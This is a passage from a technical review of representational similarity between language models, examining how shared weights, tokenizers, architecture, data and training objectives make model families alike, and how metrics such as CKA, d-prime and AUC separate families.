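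Even two copies of the same model can score low if they process different texts. Jeong also compared 16-bit and 8-bit copies of two instruct models, which scored only 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 for Mistral 7B, and attributes the low scores to the loss of precision. But the activations came from stories that each copy generated. Once rounding leads one copy to produce a different word, the two copies are processing different texts, which also affects the score. Running both copies on the same text would isolate the effect of rounding.

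### Pruned and distilled models

Pruning removes parts of a trained network, such as whole layers or some of the units in each layer. Distillation trains one network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce another's output probabilities. Meta used both to make the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models, according to its release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). It pruned them from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then trained them with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets for each token. Llama 3.2 was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, according to *Model Information*, NVIDIA's copy of the model card.

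The models' origin was still detectable after all that training. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models of different shapes, whose units no longer correspond by position. In these models, each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and multiplies them. The test pairs the units of two models by their gate values on the same text, then again by their up values. If the models share an origin, the two pairings tend to agree. Otherwise, they agree only by chance.

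Comparing every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with every layer of Llama 3.2 3B showed which of the larger model's 32 layers each of the smaller model's 28 layers came from. Pruning also reduced the hidden units in each layer from 14,336 to 8,192, and the units kept in the first layer appear to come from all over the original layer. The test also links Llama 3.2 1B directly to Llama 3.2 3B, giving a value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ for their first layers, whereas unrelated models give values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

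The two Llama models used as the positive control in the forum experiment are therefore closely related, since both were pruned from the same network and trained to imitate the same teacher models. The traces in their weights are further evidence, independent of CKA, that the two are alike.

But a high score on a pair that is alike by inheritance does not show that a procedure would detect convergence. Soft matching could give a high score to a pruned model and its parent, because pruning leaves the surviving units on their original axes, yet find almost no similarity between two networks trained from different seeds. CKA avoids this problem because it ignores rotation, but the general concern remains. The Llama pair's CKA of 0.914 is also weak evidence of how high two separately trained models could score. A cross-family score of 0.2 is far below the score of two models derived from one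 network, but it might be much closer to that of two Llama models trained separately from scratch.

A model can also inherit from another by training only on the other's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, because their tests concern only the weights. A researcher who wants to rule out this kind of inheritance has to rely largely on what the developer discloses.

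### The emotion geometry of two Llama models

The difference between inheritance and convergence affects how to interpret a prominent result in Jeong's study. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of any two models from different releases, at 0.919 for the instruct versions and 0.910 for the base versions. The other nine pairs of instruct models, excluding those with Gemma, averaged 0.82, and the lowest-scoring pair, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, scored 0.742. Jeong concludes that a family's architecture, data lineage and training pipeline leave a signature on how its models represent emotions, and that this signature persists across a 2.7-fold difference in size.

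The smaller of the two Llama models began as a pruned copy of the larger one and then learned from its outputs, though Jeong describes the two as sharing an architectural lineage but trained at different times on different mixtures of data. The smaller model's score against the larger one (0.919) is almost identical to the score between its own base and instruct versions (0.918), which is unsurprising if both comparisons are between a model and a modified copy of it.

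Jeong's second piece of evidence is that the layer used for analysis, where the emotions are furthest apart, lies at nearly the same relative depth in both Llama models, 39.3% in the smaller and 37.5% in the larger. Inheritance could explain this too. Counting from zero, the selected layers are layer 11 in the 3B model and layer 12 in the 8B model. If Meta removed four of the 8B model's 32 layers and kept the rest in order, layer 11 of the 3B model would come from somewhere between layers 11 and 15 of the 8B model. The two selected layers may well be the same layer, or close neighbours, in the original network.

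Families may still have signatures of this kind, but inheritance would produce a high score for this pair whether or not they do, and the study has no other same-family pair. Jeong suggests testing other families with several sizes, such as Qwen 2.5. That would help only if the developer trained each size separately.

### Other sizes and later generations

The Pythia models are a better choice for such a test. EleutherAI trained each size from its own random weights on the Pile, and reports presenting the text to all of them in the same order. Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B therefore share data, a tokenizer and a training method, but no weights. Any similarity between them, beyond what the tokenizer and architecture produce without learning, is convergence under shared conditions. This distinguishes them from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which are also two sizes from one release with one tokenizer.

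Convergence under shared conditions is still weaker evidence than convergence under different ones. Two models trained on the same text may both learn the peculiarities of that text, and a high score for the Pythia pair would not show which of the shared conditions caused it.

Version numbers are an even poorer guide to shared weights than sizes are. Zhu and colleagues found no sign of shared weights between Llama 1 and Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, or between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at 70 billion. But Llama 3.2 3B inherited weights directly from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama 3.2 vision models are even closer to their predecessors, because Meta added image-processing parts to finished Llama 3.1 models and left the language weights unchanged while training those parts. Comparing one of these vision models with the original Llama 3.1 model on text alone would come close to comparing a network with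 itself.

Some models share little more than an architecture. Amber, from the open research project LLM360, and OpenLLaMA both use the design of Llama 7B, but Zhu and colleagues found no sign that either model's weights came from Llama 2. Few people would call these models a family, since different organisations released them. They could still be useful as weakly related models, because a procedure that gives them a high similarity score may be responding to the architecture. The Goldfish models, from a single developer, also share an architecture, but each was trained on a different language.

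### Pairs that differ only in their seed

The strictest control without inheritance is a pair of networks trained by the same recipe that differ only in their seeds. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models this way, with different starting weights and the same data in a different order. Across four checkpoints, their tests gave broadly scattered values, as expected for models without a common origin.

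Researchers used seed pairs to test similarity scores well before the current generation of language models. In Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 layer-matching test, linear CKA passed almost perfectly on image classifiers. Rahamim and Belinkov (2023) repeated the test on transformers in *ContraSim*, and CKA did less well. They used the MultiBERTs, which are 25 versions of the language model BERT with different starting weights, and ten vision transformers they trained themselves.

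| Networks and test data | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Penn Treebank | 72% | 38% |
| BERT, WikiText | 77% | 55% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 47% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 75% | 45% |

The percentages show how often each score matched a layer to the one at the same depth in the other network. PWCCA is a version of canonical correlation that gives more weight to the directions that matter more in the representation. Guessing among BERT's twelve layers would succeed about 8% of the time, so both scores do better than chance, but CKA misses about a quarter of the matches.

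Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether changing the seed affects a similarity score more than moving to another layer, averaging over five pairs of BERT models. By CKA, layer 7 of one network is closer to layer 7 of the other network than to layers 4 or 10 of its own, as one would hope. By PWCCA, layer 7 is closer to every other layer of its own network than to layer 7 of the other network. Procrustes distance fell between the two and distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

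CKA passes this test partly because it is insensitive to many differences, including some that matter. Ding and colleagues then used the distance between seed twins as the threshold for a detectable change. They deleted principal components (the independent directions along which activations vary) from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a simple classifier on what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

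With all components present, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The CKA distance from the original representation exceeded the distance between seed twins (networks that differ only in their random seed) only after 97% of the components had been removed, when accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance passed the same threshold at 85% of components removed and 70% accuracy, and PWCCA at 55% and 75%. A representation can therefore lose much of the information a classifier could use and still be as close to the original, as measured by CKA, as a seed twin's representation is.

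In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used a seed pair as an upper reference, a method close to the one this report describes. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. For every layer of each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activations into 24,576 features. They then ran a million tokens through both models and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

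These best correlations averaged 0.74. When the researchers replaced Mamba with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, the average was 0.76. They also trained a second set of autoencoders on the original Pythia model and got 0.81, so even comparing a network with itself gives a score well below 1 under this procedure. Compared with the seed pair, changing the architecture as well as the seed lowers the average by only 0.02. Without the two Pythia comparisons, a reader could take 0.74 as evidence that a substantial part of what Pythia represents has no counterpart in Mamba.

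That gap may be larger than it looks, for two reasons. First, Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba but about 295,000 in the second Pythia model, and the best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates. Second, Wang and colleagues report that the features with correlations close to 1 are mostly simple ones that respond to individual tokens. Such features are easy to match in any model with the same tokenizer, which brings the averages for Mamba and the second Pythia model closer together.

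A seed pair also has a weakness as a positive control, because training two networks with the same recipe does not ensure that they end up alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much the next-token predictions of Pythia models depend on the seed over the course of training. It uses five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

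At the start of training the models agree, but only because they all give nearly the same probability to every token. They become more alike as they learn how common each token is. From about step 256 they diverge sharply as they start to use context, and from about step 2,000 they slowly converge again. Larger models converge faster, while the smallest hardly converge at all and end training about as far apart as they began. Models from different seeds agree well on common words and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they end up further apart than they were before training.

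Fehlauer and colleagues studied predictions, and representations may behave differently. Still, their results suggest that a low score for two very small seed twins could come from a real difference between the networks or from a fault in the procedure. Larger twins would be a safer control, but they are expensive to train. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters each, but on only 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train Llama 2. A researcher who wants a control at the scale of widely used models will often have to settle for models of two sizes or two generations, and should then check for inheritance.

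### Where authors draw the line

Authors do not agree on which models count as one family. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills during training, counts OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 as two families. It counts Amber and Crystal, both from LLM360, as one, although it describes their training data as very different, mainly natural language for Amber and code for Crystal.

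How models are divided into families affects any comparison of within-family and cross-family pairs, though only slightly in this case. Liu and colleagues report a rank correlation between the skill orders of every two models. Their published values average 0.82 within families and 0.81 across families. Treating the OLMo models as one family, and Amber and Crystal as two, changes these averages to 0.83 and 0.81. The change is small because the order of skills depends so little on family. For instance, OLMo-2 7B has a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo-3 7B but only 0.80 with the smaller OLMo-2 1B.

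The label matters more in Jeong's study, which lists Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 as separate families in its table of models but elsewhere calls them a within-family pair. Jeong treats their score of 0.919 as evidence of a family signature. The same score is the top of the 0.74 to 0.92 range that Jeong cites as evidence that models with different architectures represent emotions in nearly the same way.

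## Which shared ingredients make relatives alike

Members of a model family usually have several things in common. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B share a tokenizer, an architecture, training data, a training objective and, because Meta pruned both from the same network, some of their weights. Gemma and Qwen are alike only in broad outline, as transformers trained to predict the next token. If the Llama pair scores 0.9 for similarity and the Gemma and Qwen pair scores 0.2, any of the additional things the Llama models share could explain the gap, alone or in combination.

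Separating the causes of similarity requires pairs that share some ingredients but not others. Scoring more same-family and cross-family pairs would not help, because each new same-family pair shares all the ingredients and each new cross-family pair lacks most of them. The causes matter because they determine what the control tests. If a high score comes mainly from a shared tokenizer, it is not evidence that the procedure would detect shared learning.

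Released models rarely differ in only one ingredient. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compares how 19 language models treat a repeated token, and finds that sharing a family predicts agreement better than sharing a tokenizer. But the models fall into only seven tokenizer groups, so the study can't rule out a contribution from the tokenizer. It also can't separate the effects of architecture and training schedule.

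### An early comparison of families

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) reported the family effect early and pointed out the problem with it. They ran versions of ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet on the same sentences and compared the vectors of individual words. The original ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward, while the other three are transformers. Models from the same family were more alike than models from different families, both by linear CKA and by a score based on matching individual units. Models from different families were still fairly similar by CKA, but few of their individual units matched.

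Wu, Belinkov and colleagues named training data as a possible confounder, because models within a family had learned from the same text, unlike models from different families. They thought this was difficult to control for, since training was expensive and developers kept moving to larger datasets instead of a common one. They did compare networks with random weights, which have not learned from any data, and found that models from the same family, either GPT2 or XLNet, were still more alike than models from different families. They concluded that something intrinsic to a family makes its members alike, regardless of data or training.

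That result doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of the tokenizer, because two untrained GPT2 models share both, and a shared tokenizer can make even untrained networks look alike. The untrained networks also had little in common with trained ones, except that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained models. So what untrained relatives share probably doesn't account for most of what trained relatives share.

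*Convergence Without Understanding* makes a stronger claim about architecture. Its randomly initialised language models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and the study infers that much of the similarity between language models is architectural. The bias of plain CKA offers a simpler explanation. If two matrices contain only independent random numbers, with n inputs and p units each, their plain CKA is about

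p / (p + n)

With the study's 800 problems and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 0.84 for two networks with nothing in common. Trained networks concentrate their variation in fewer directions, which acts like a smaller p and reduces the bias. Untrained networks do not output independent random numbers, so the formula is only a rough guide, but two networks could probably score 0.864 without sharing an architecture. Debiased CKA on the same networks would show how much similarity remains.

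### Tokenizer and embeddings

Two models with the same tokenizer have embeddings (the vectors they look up for each token) for the same tokens, and if their training data also match, each token appears with the same relative frequency in both models' training. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, sampled the same 20,000 tokens from models within a family, correlated the models' tables of distances between embeddings, and found high correlations in most families. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) found that two sizes of the multilingual model XLM-R share, on average, about 60 of each token's 100 nearest neighbours.

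These embeddings are learned, so their similarity does not come from the tokenizer alone. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) partly separates the effects of training and the tokenizer by comparing only 7,460 first names that every tokenizer in the study keeps whole, so differences in how tokenizers split words can't directly affect the comparison. The embeddings of these names had an average linear CKA of 0.694 within families and 0.544 between families. Gemma's 12B and 27B models scored 0.899, while Llama 8B and OLMo 32B, which come from different developers, scored 0.667.

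The family effect therefore persists when the tokens are the same, although the study doesn't show whether shared lineage, tokenizer design, architecture or data causes it. The absolute values are less informative. If the study used plain CKA, part of the between-family score may be bias, because the formula above gives about 0.35 for unrelated random embeddings of width 4,096.

Shared words affect alignment most in the early layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* gave one model intact sentences and another model the same sentences with the words scrambled. In the first layer, the two models aligned nearly as well as when both received intact sentences, and better than when the second model received a paraphrase. In the second-to-last layer, RSA was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases and 0.22 for scrambled ones. A high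 score between early layers, like the one the two Llama models reach at layer 0, may therefore reflect little more than which words a text contains. That explanation is less plausible for a high score between later layers.

Models with different tokenizers can also agree closely in what they predict. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measures the distances between a model's next-token distributions in different contexts, then correlates these distances between two models, as RSA does for activations. After converting predictions to a common set of outcomes, it reports an agreement of 0.91 across tokenizers. The conversion merges finer distinctions and brings the models' predictions closer together, so 0.91 may overstate the agreement, but close agreement clearly doesn't require a shared tokenizer.

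The most direct test is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. *TokSuite* (2025) does this and trains two extra models with different seeds to see how much its results depend on the starting weights. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains several seeds for each of five tokenizers. It treats a difference in average performance as larger than run-to-run variation only if it is about twice the standard deviation expected between two seeds. Both studies measure performance, not representations. Comparing their models' activations would provide the control pair that the Llama experiment lacked.

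### Architecture

An architecture determines how information can move between tokens and which solutions training can easily reach. If this constrains what networks learn, changing only the architecture should make two networks noticeably less similar.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a set of models that makes this comparison possible. The Parc ("parallel architecture") models use three designs: the Pythia transformer, Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. They trained six seeds of each design, for a total of 18 models with 130 to 169 million parameters each. All use the Pythia tokenizer, and models with the same seed saw the same sequences of web text at the same steps.

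They recorded the log-probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in context. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.93, whether they differed only in seed or also in architecture. Because 0.93 is the minimum across both kinds of pair, it does not show how much lower the correlation is when the architecture differs.

The models' outputs agree, and simple text statistics account for much of that agreement. After the earliest training steps, the frequency of words and short word sequences, together with similarity in meaning to the context, explains at least half the variance in every model's log-probabilities. Two networks that had learned only how common each word is would agree well on this measure, even if their internal representations differed. Michaelov and colleagues released 73 checkpoints of each model, so other researchers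 can score the activations directly.

Comparisons of the networks' internals support the same conclusion. In the feature comparison by Wang and colleagues, Mamba matched Pythia almost as well as a second Pythia model did. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) tests the reverse case, keeping the architecture the same while other ingredients change. It compares how transformers distribute their attention over the tokens of a document. Models with the same architecture from different developers had an average agreement of 0.788, and models that shared neither developer, data nor tokenizer had 0.755. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.060 and 0.088).

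A shared architecture therefore seems to add little to the similarity between trained networks, at least for language models that all predict the next token. It may matter more in other settings.

### Training data

Two networks that learn from the same examples fit many of the same regularities, including accidental ones. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks of the same design on two datasets and varied the share of examples that appeared in both. This share was the same within every class, so both networks always saw the same classes.

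The experiments covered image classifiers (ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet), autoencoders that learn to reconstruct images, and small GPT-style language models trained on simple stories or Shakespeare. Li and colleagues trained ten pairs per dataset for images and six for text, each with its own seed, and computed CKA on inputs both like and unlike the training data. Pairs with more overlap had higher similarity in nearly all models and datasets.

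Even when the two datasets in this design don't overlap, they come from the same source, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing the same examples. Two language-model developers may also collect different kinds of text. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) varies the kind of data by training one design of object detector on real or computer-generated street images. Averaged over all layers, a detector trained on real images and one trained on synthetic images had a CKA of 0.59, while two detectors trained on synthetic images had 0.76 to 0.78, depending on the seed. The effect was concentrated near the output. The real-synthetic pair scored about 0.7 in the layers that extract visual features, but only about 0.3 in the layers that produce the detections.

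For larger language models, the Pile provides a natural experiment, because several organisations trained different models on it. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 short prompts and compared each model's 20 most probable next tokens. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over prompts. To correct for words that are common everywhere, they subtracted the score obtained when the two lists came from different prompts.

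Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.43 against one another. GPT-NeoX-20B, a separate project by the same organisation, also scored 0.43 against Pythia, as did the RWKV models, which have a different architecture. The Cerebras-GPT models, which come from another organisation and use a different tokenizer and recipe, scored 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15. Most of the similarity among the Pile-trained models therefore remains when the architecture changes, and much of it remains when the tokenizer and developer change.

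The similarity also appears before the models have learned many facts. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models of different sizes already scored 0.25, although the correct answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts, so converging on the right answers can't explain the similarity. The order of the data made no detectable difference.

This is the best evidence here that shared data matters for models with billions of parameters, but the score is based on predicted words, and a corpus may shape which words a model expects more than how it represents inputs internally. The Pile models also come from the same few years, so they share much of that period's practice as well as their data.

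### Training objective

The objective is what a network is trained to do, such as predicting the next word or naming the object in a picture. It determines which differences between inputs the network has to represent. For instance, a classifier that only has to name shapes can discard colour.

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues included one model that partly separates the effect of the training objective from that of the architecture. Transformer-ELMo is a transformer trained on ELMo's objective, which is to predict the next word reading forwards and the previous word reading backwards. Its layers were more like those of the recurrent ELMo models and GPT, which predicts the next word, than those of BERT and XLNet, which are transformers with other objectives. The researchers inferred that the objective has a considerable influence, but this rests on a single model, and BERT and XLNet were also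 trained on different text.

Li and colleagues tested the objective more cleanly by keeping the images fixed and changing only the labels. Each image in their dataset contains a shape, a digit and a colour. At the lowest level of task overlap, one network learns to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learns two attributes, one of them shared, and at the highest level both learn all three. Similarity rose with task overlap and with data overlap, and it rose most when the two were combined.

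But the tasks also become more detailed as they become more alike. The number of classes rises from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 800 for both networks at the highest. A network that must distinguish 800 combinations can discard less information, and this alone could make two networks more similar. The design includes no pair in which both networks learn only the shape, which would have helped separate the effect of sharing a task from the effect of the task being demanding.

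Hermann and Lampinen addressed the same question earlier in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), crossing two architectures with several visual tasks. RSA scores depended most on the feature that the networks had learned to report, even when another feature was strongly correlated with it. They also give an example in which two networks can both solve exclusive-or (detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on) with tables of distances that correlate negatively. A shared objective therefore does not guarantee a high score, particularly when the task has several solutions.

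Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied 64 large vision models. Training variants of such models that differ in only one ingredient would be impractical. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each of 23 image datasets. For every two datasets, they then correlated the scores to see whether model pairs that were relatively similar on one were also relatively similar on the other. The average correlation was 0.756.

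This consistency depended mainly on the training objective. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between models trained on captioned images and models trained on labelled classes. Model size made a modest difference, and architecture made little. Models trained on captioned images were also the most alike in their actual scores, whatever their architecture.

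Ciernik and colleagues warn that training objective and training data are partly confounded. Only the image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised. Their main result concerns whether the ranking of pairs holds across datasets, not how high the scores are, so a same-family pair could have a stable rank and a low score, or the reverse.

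### Inherited weights

Sharing weights usually has the largest effect, because the relatives start from the same solution. *REEF* (2024), which uses CKA to detect copied models, compared Llama 2 7B with models derived from it and found an average CKA similarity of 0.993 between corresponding layers. Unrelated models scored much lower.

Two of the studies above group model pairs by what they share, which allows a rough comparison of inheritance with the other ingredients. The scales differ, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

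| What the two models share | Agreement in attention | Overlap in predicted tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (one derived from the other) | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Family, but not size | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Recipe and data, but not seed | 0.82 | – |
| Data, but not weights or size | – | 0.35 |
| Architecture, but not developer | 0.79 | – |
| Nothing documented | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Inherited weights rank first in the attention column, and shared data ranks first in the token column. The rankings may differ because the studies used different kinds of derived models. The attention study compares base models with their ordinary instruct versions. The derived models in the token study are three DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which inherited their weights and were then trained to imitate another model's reasoning. That training probably changed their predictions a lot. An ordinary pair in the same study,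 Qwen2.5-32B and its instruct version, had an uncorrected overlap of 0.81, while the Pythia pairs reached at most 0.51.

The value in the row for seeds is not directly comparable with the value for models of different sizes, because the study scored the seed pairs on longer documents. This may be why the seed pairs agree less, even though both models have the same size and recipe. Some pairs of different sizes may also share weights, as the Llama 3.2 models do.

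### Family and release date in 43 language models

Researchers can use a statistical model to try to separate the ingredients without new training runs. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues applied this approach to 43 language models from ten families in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024), which they later revised to include newer models.

They ran each model on 7,700 artificial sentences with 12 known linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause and the main verb. For each layer, they fitted a formula that predicts the distance between two sentences' vectors from the features on which the sentences differ. They then shuffled one feature at a time. The worse the predictions became, the more important that feature was to how the layer arranges sentences. The list of importances is the layer's linguistic signature. To compare models of different depth, they aligned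 the sequences of signatures from first layer to last, stretching one where necessary.

Finally, they tested which model properties predict the distances between signatures. Release date was the strongest predictor, followed by family. Parameter count, depth and the amount of training text mattered less, and architecture class added little.

Jalouzot and colleagues use release date as a stand-in for design choices and training methods that changed together over the years, including the kind of training data, which they could not measure separately. Family also combines several factors, namely the tokenizer, the training recipe and sometimes inheritance through distillation, since the study's Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 families include distilled models. The weak effect of architecture agrees with the Parc results, although only three of the ten families are not transformers.

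One example shows how the bundles can mislead. A middle layer of Pythia-6.9B had a signature close to that of a layer in Mamba-790M and far from that of a layer in Qwen3-4B, which resembles Pythia in architecture and size. This may be evidence that architecture is unimportant. But the original Mamba models, like Pythia, were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer, so the example also fits the view that data or tokenizer matters most. The signatures also cover only the 12 chosen features, so two models could match on those and differ elsewhere.

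### The crossed design

Researchers can separate the ingredients by training networks on every combination of them. In the simplest version, a researcher picks two architectures and two datasets and trains each of the four combinations from three seeds. The resulting 12 networks form 66 pairs, of which 12 differ only in seed, 18 in architecture but not data, 18 in data but not architecture, and 18 in both.

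Suppose pairs that differ only in seed have an average similarity of 0.80. If changing the architecture lowers the average to 0.75 and changing the data lowers it to 0.50, changing the data has six times the effect on this scale. If the two effects add, pairs that differ in both will average 0.45. A much lower average would mean that changing the data lowers similarity more when the architecture changes too.

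The same logic applies to the other ingredients. Each row of the table compares one kind of pair with seed twins, which are two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. The seed twins' score measures how much two models differ even when their recipe is the same.

| Pair | What its distance from the seed twins measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different architecture, same data and tokenizer | Effect of architecture | Parc-Pythia and Parc-Mamba |
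| Different data, same architecture and tokenizer | Effect of data | Two networks of one design trained on separate datasets |
| Different tokenizer, same architecture and text | Effect of tokenizer | Two *TokSuite* models |
| Different objective, same architecture and data | Effect of objective | Two classifiers with the same images but different labels |
| One model fine-tuned from the other | Effect of inherited weights | A base model and its instruct version |
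| Same recipe, both untrained | What the pair shares without learning | Two GPT2 models with random weights |

Each combination needs several seeds because a difference between two single runs might be chance. The pairs are not independent, since each of the 12 networks appears in 11 of them, so treating them as 66 separate observations would overstate the certainty. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) addresses this problem in a small experiment that trains ten seeds of a GPT-style model on each of three objectives, giving 45 pairs per objective. Its tests match runs by seed across objectives and account for pairs that share a model.

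Researchers can't always vary the ingredients one at a time, even with unlimited computing. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces produces more tokens from the same text. To give four models equal amounts of text, TokSuite needed 100,000 training steps with Llama's tokenizer and 161,938 with one called Comma. Researchers can hold either the text or the number of steps constant, but not both. Architectures raise a similar problem, because each trains best with its own settings. Michaelov and colleagues used each design's original settings where they could, so the models they compared differed in settings as well as architecture.

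The amount of computing required is the main obstacle for large models. Repeating the simplest design with every combination of two tokenizers and two objectives raises the number of runs from 12 to 48, and each run trains a network from scratch. If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, all 18 Parc models together took less than a two-thousandth of the computing needed to train Llama 2 7B once. A company that spends heavily on one large model has little reason to train dozens of versions with different ingredients.

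Crossed designs are therefore mostly limited to small networks, and their results may not carry over to large ones. For example, the smallest Pythia models hardly converge across seeds, while larger ones do, so the seed twins' score changes with size. For models with billions of parameters, researchers mostly have to look for released models that happen to share one ingredient and differ in others, as the Pile models do.

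## How well different scores separate families

Researchers can also use model families to test the scores themselves. If they assume that models in one family are more alike than models from different families, they can compute many scores on the same collection of models and see which ones tell the families apart. A score that gives much the same values to same-family and cross-family pairs is of little use in a same-family control, because the cross-family result could never fall clearly below the same-family reference.

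### Four measures of separation

The usual measure of separation is d-prime (d′), from signal detection theory. It divides the gap between the average within-family score and the average cross-family score by the typical spread of the scores:

d′ = (μ_within − μ_cross) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_cross))

where μ is a mean and σ² a variance. Take two invented families of three models each, which form six within-family pairs and nine cross-family pairs:

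- Within: 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9
- Cross: 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7

The means are 0.8 and 0.5. The variances are 0.0067 and 0.0133, which average 0.01, and the square root of that is 0.1. So d′ is 0.3/0.1 = 3, meaning that the gap between the means is three times the typical spread.

The contrastive ratio divides the gap by the sum of the two means, here 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. It ignores the spread.

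The silhouette scores individual models instead of pairs. It uses distances, which can be obtained from similarities, for example by subtracting them from 1. If a is a model's average distance to its relatives and b is its average distance to the other family, its silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A model with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 gets 0.6, and a model closer on average to the other family than to its own gets a negative value.

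ROC-AUC, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen within-family pair scores higher than a randomly chosen cross-family pair, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when the score carries no information about family and 1 when every within-family pair scores higher than every cross-family pair. With the invented scores, the within-family pair scores higher in 52 of the 54 comparisons and ties in the other two, so the AUC is 53/54, or about 0.98.

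Suppose a second score gives each pair 0.9 plus a tenth of its first score. The d′, silhouette and AUC stay the same, but the contrastive ratio drops from 0.23 to 0.016. The contrastive ratio is therefore a poor way to compare scores that use different parts of the scale.

### Thirty-five vision models

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to 35 vision models, and they extended the work to more scores in 2026. All the models were trained on the same labelled photographs, ImageNet-1k, so differences in training data can't explain the results. A family here means an architecture combined with a type of training. There are 14 convolutional networks trained with labels and four trained without, four vision transformers trained with labels and five trained without, and four each of two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin.

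The table gives the 2025 values where they exist. The values for linear CKA and the two versions of canonical correlation, PWCCA and SVCCA, come from the 2026 version, in which the Procrustes value changed slightly to 2.96 and the linear predictivity value to 2.09.

| Score | Mean d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | – | – |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
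| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 | – | – |
| SVCCA | 1.02 | – | – |

Wu and colleagues found similar patterns on three other image collections.

The d′ values for RSA and linear predictivity are higher than their AUCs would imply if the scores followed two normal distributions with equal variance. In that case, the AUC would be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. RSA's d′ of 3.95 would then give an AUC of about 0.997, but its actual AUC is 0.926, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.0. For linear predictivity, the AUC of 0.81 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, but the actual d′ is 2.02.

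Part of the reason is that the two columns combine scores differently. Wu and colleagues computed d′ separately for each pair of families and averaged the results, whereas the AUC pools all pairs of models. Suppose one comparison of two families has within-family scores of 0.9 and cross-family scores of 0.7, and another has 0.6 and 0.4. Each comparison separates its families perfectly, but when the scores are pooled, the cross-family 0.7 is higher than the within-family 0.6, and the AUC is only 0.75. A few very large values can also dominate an average of d′. Such values arise easily when a family of four models has only six within-family scores and these happen to lie close together.

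The pooled AUC is also biased, because it depends heavily on how alike the 14 convolutional networks trained on labels are. The 35 models form 125 within-family pairs and 470 cross-family pairs. These 14 networks, which range from AlexNet (2012) to the 152-layer ResNet, account for 91 of the 125 within-family pairs.

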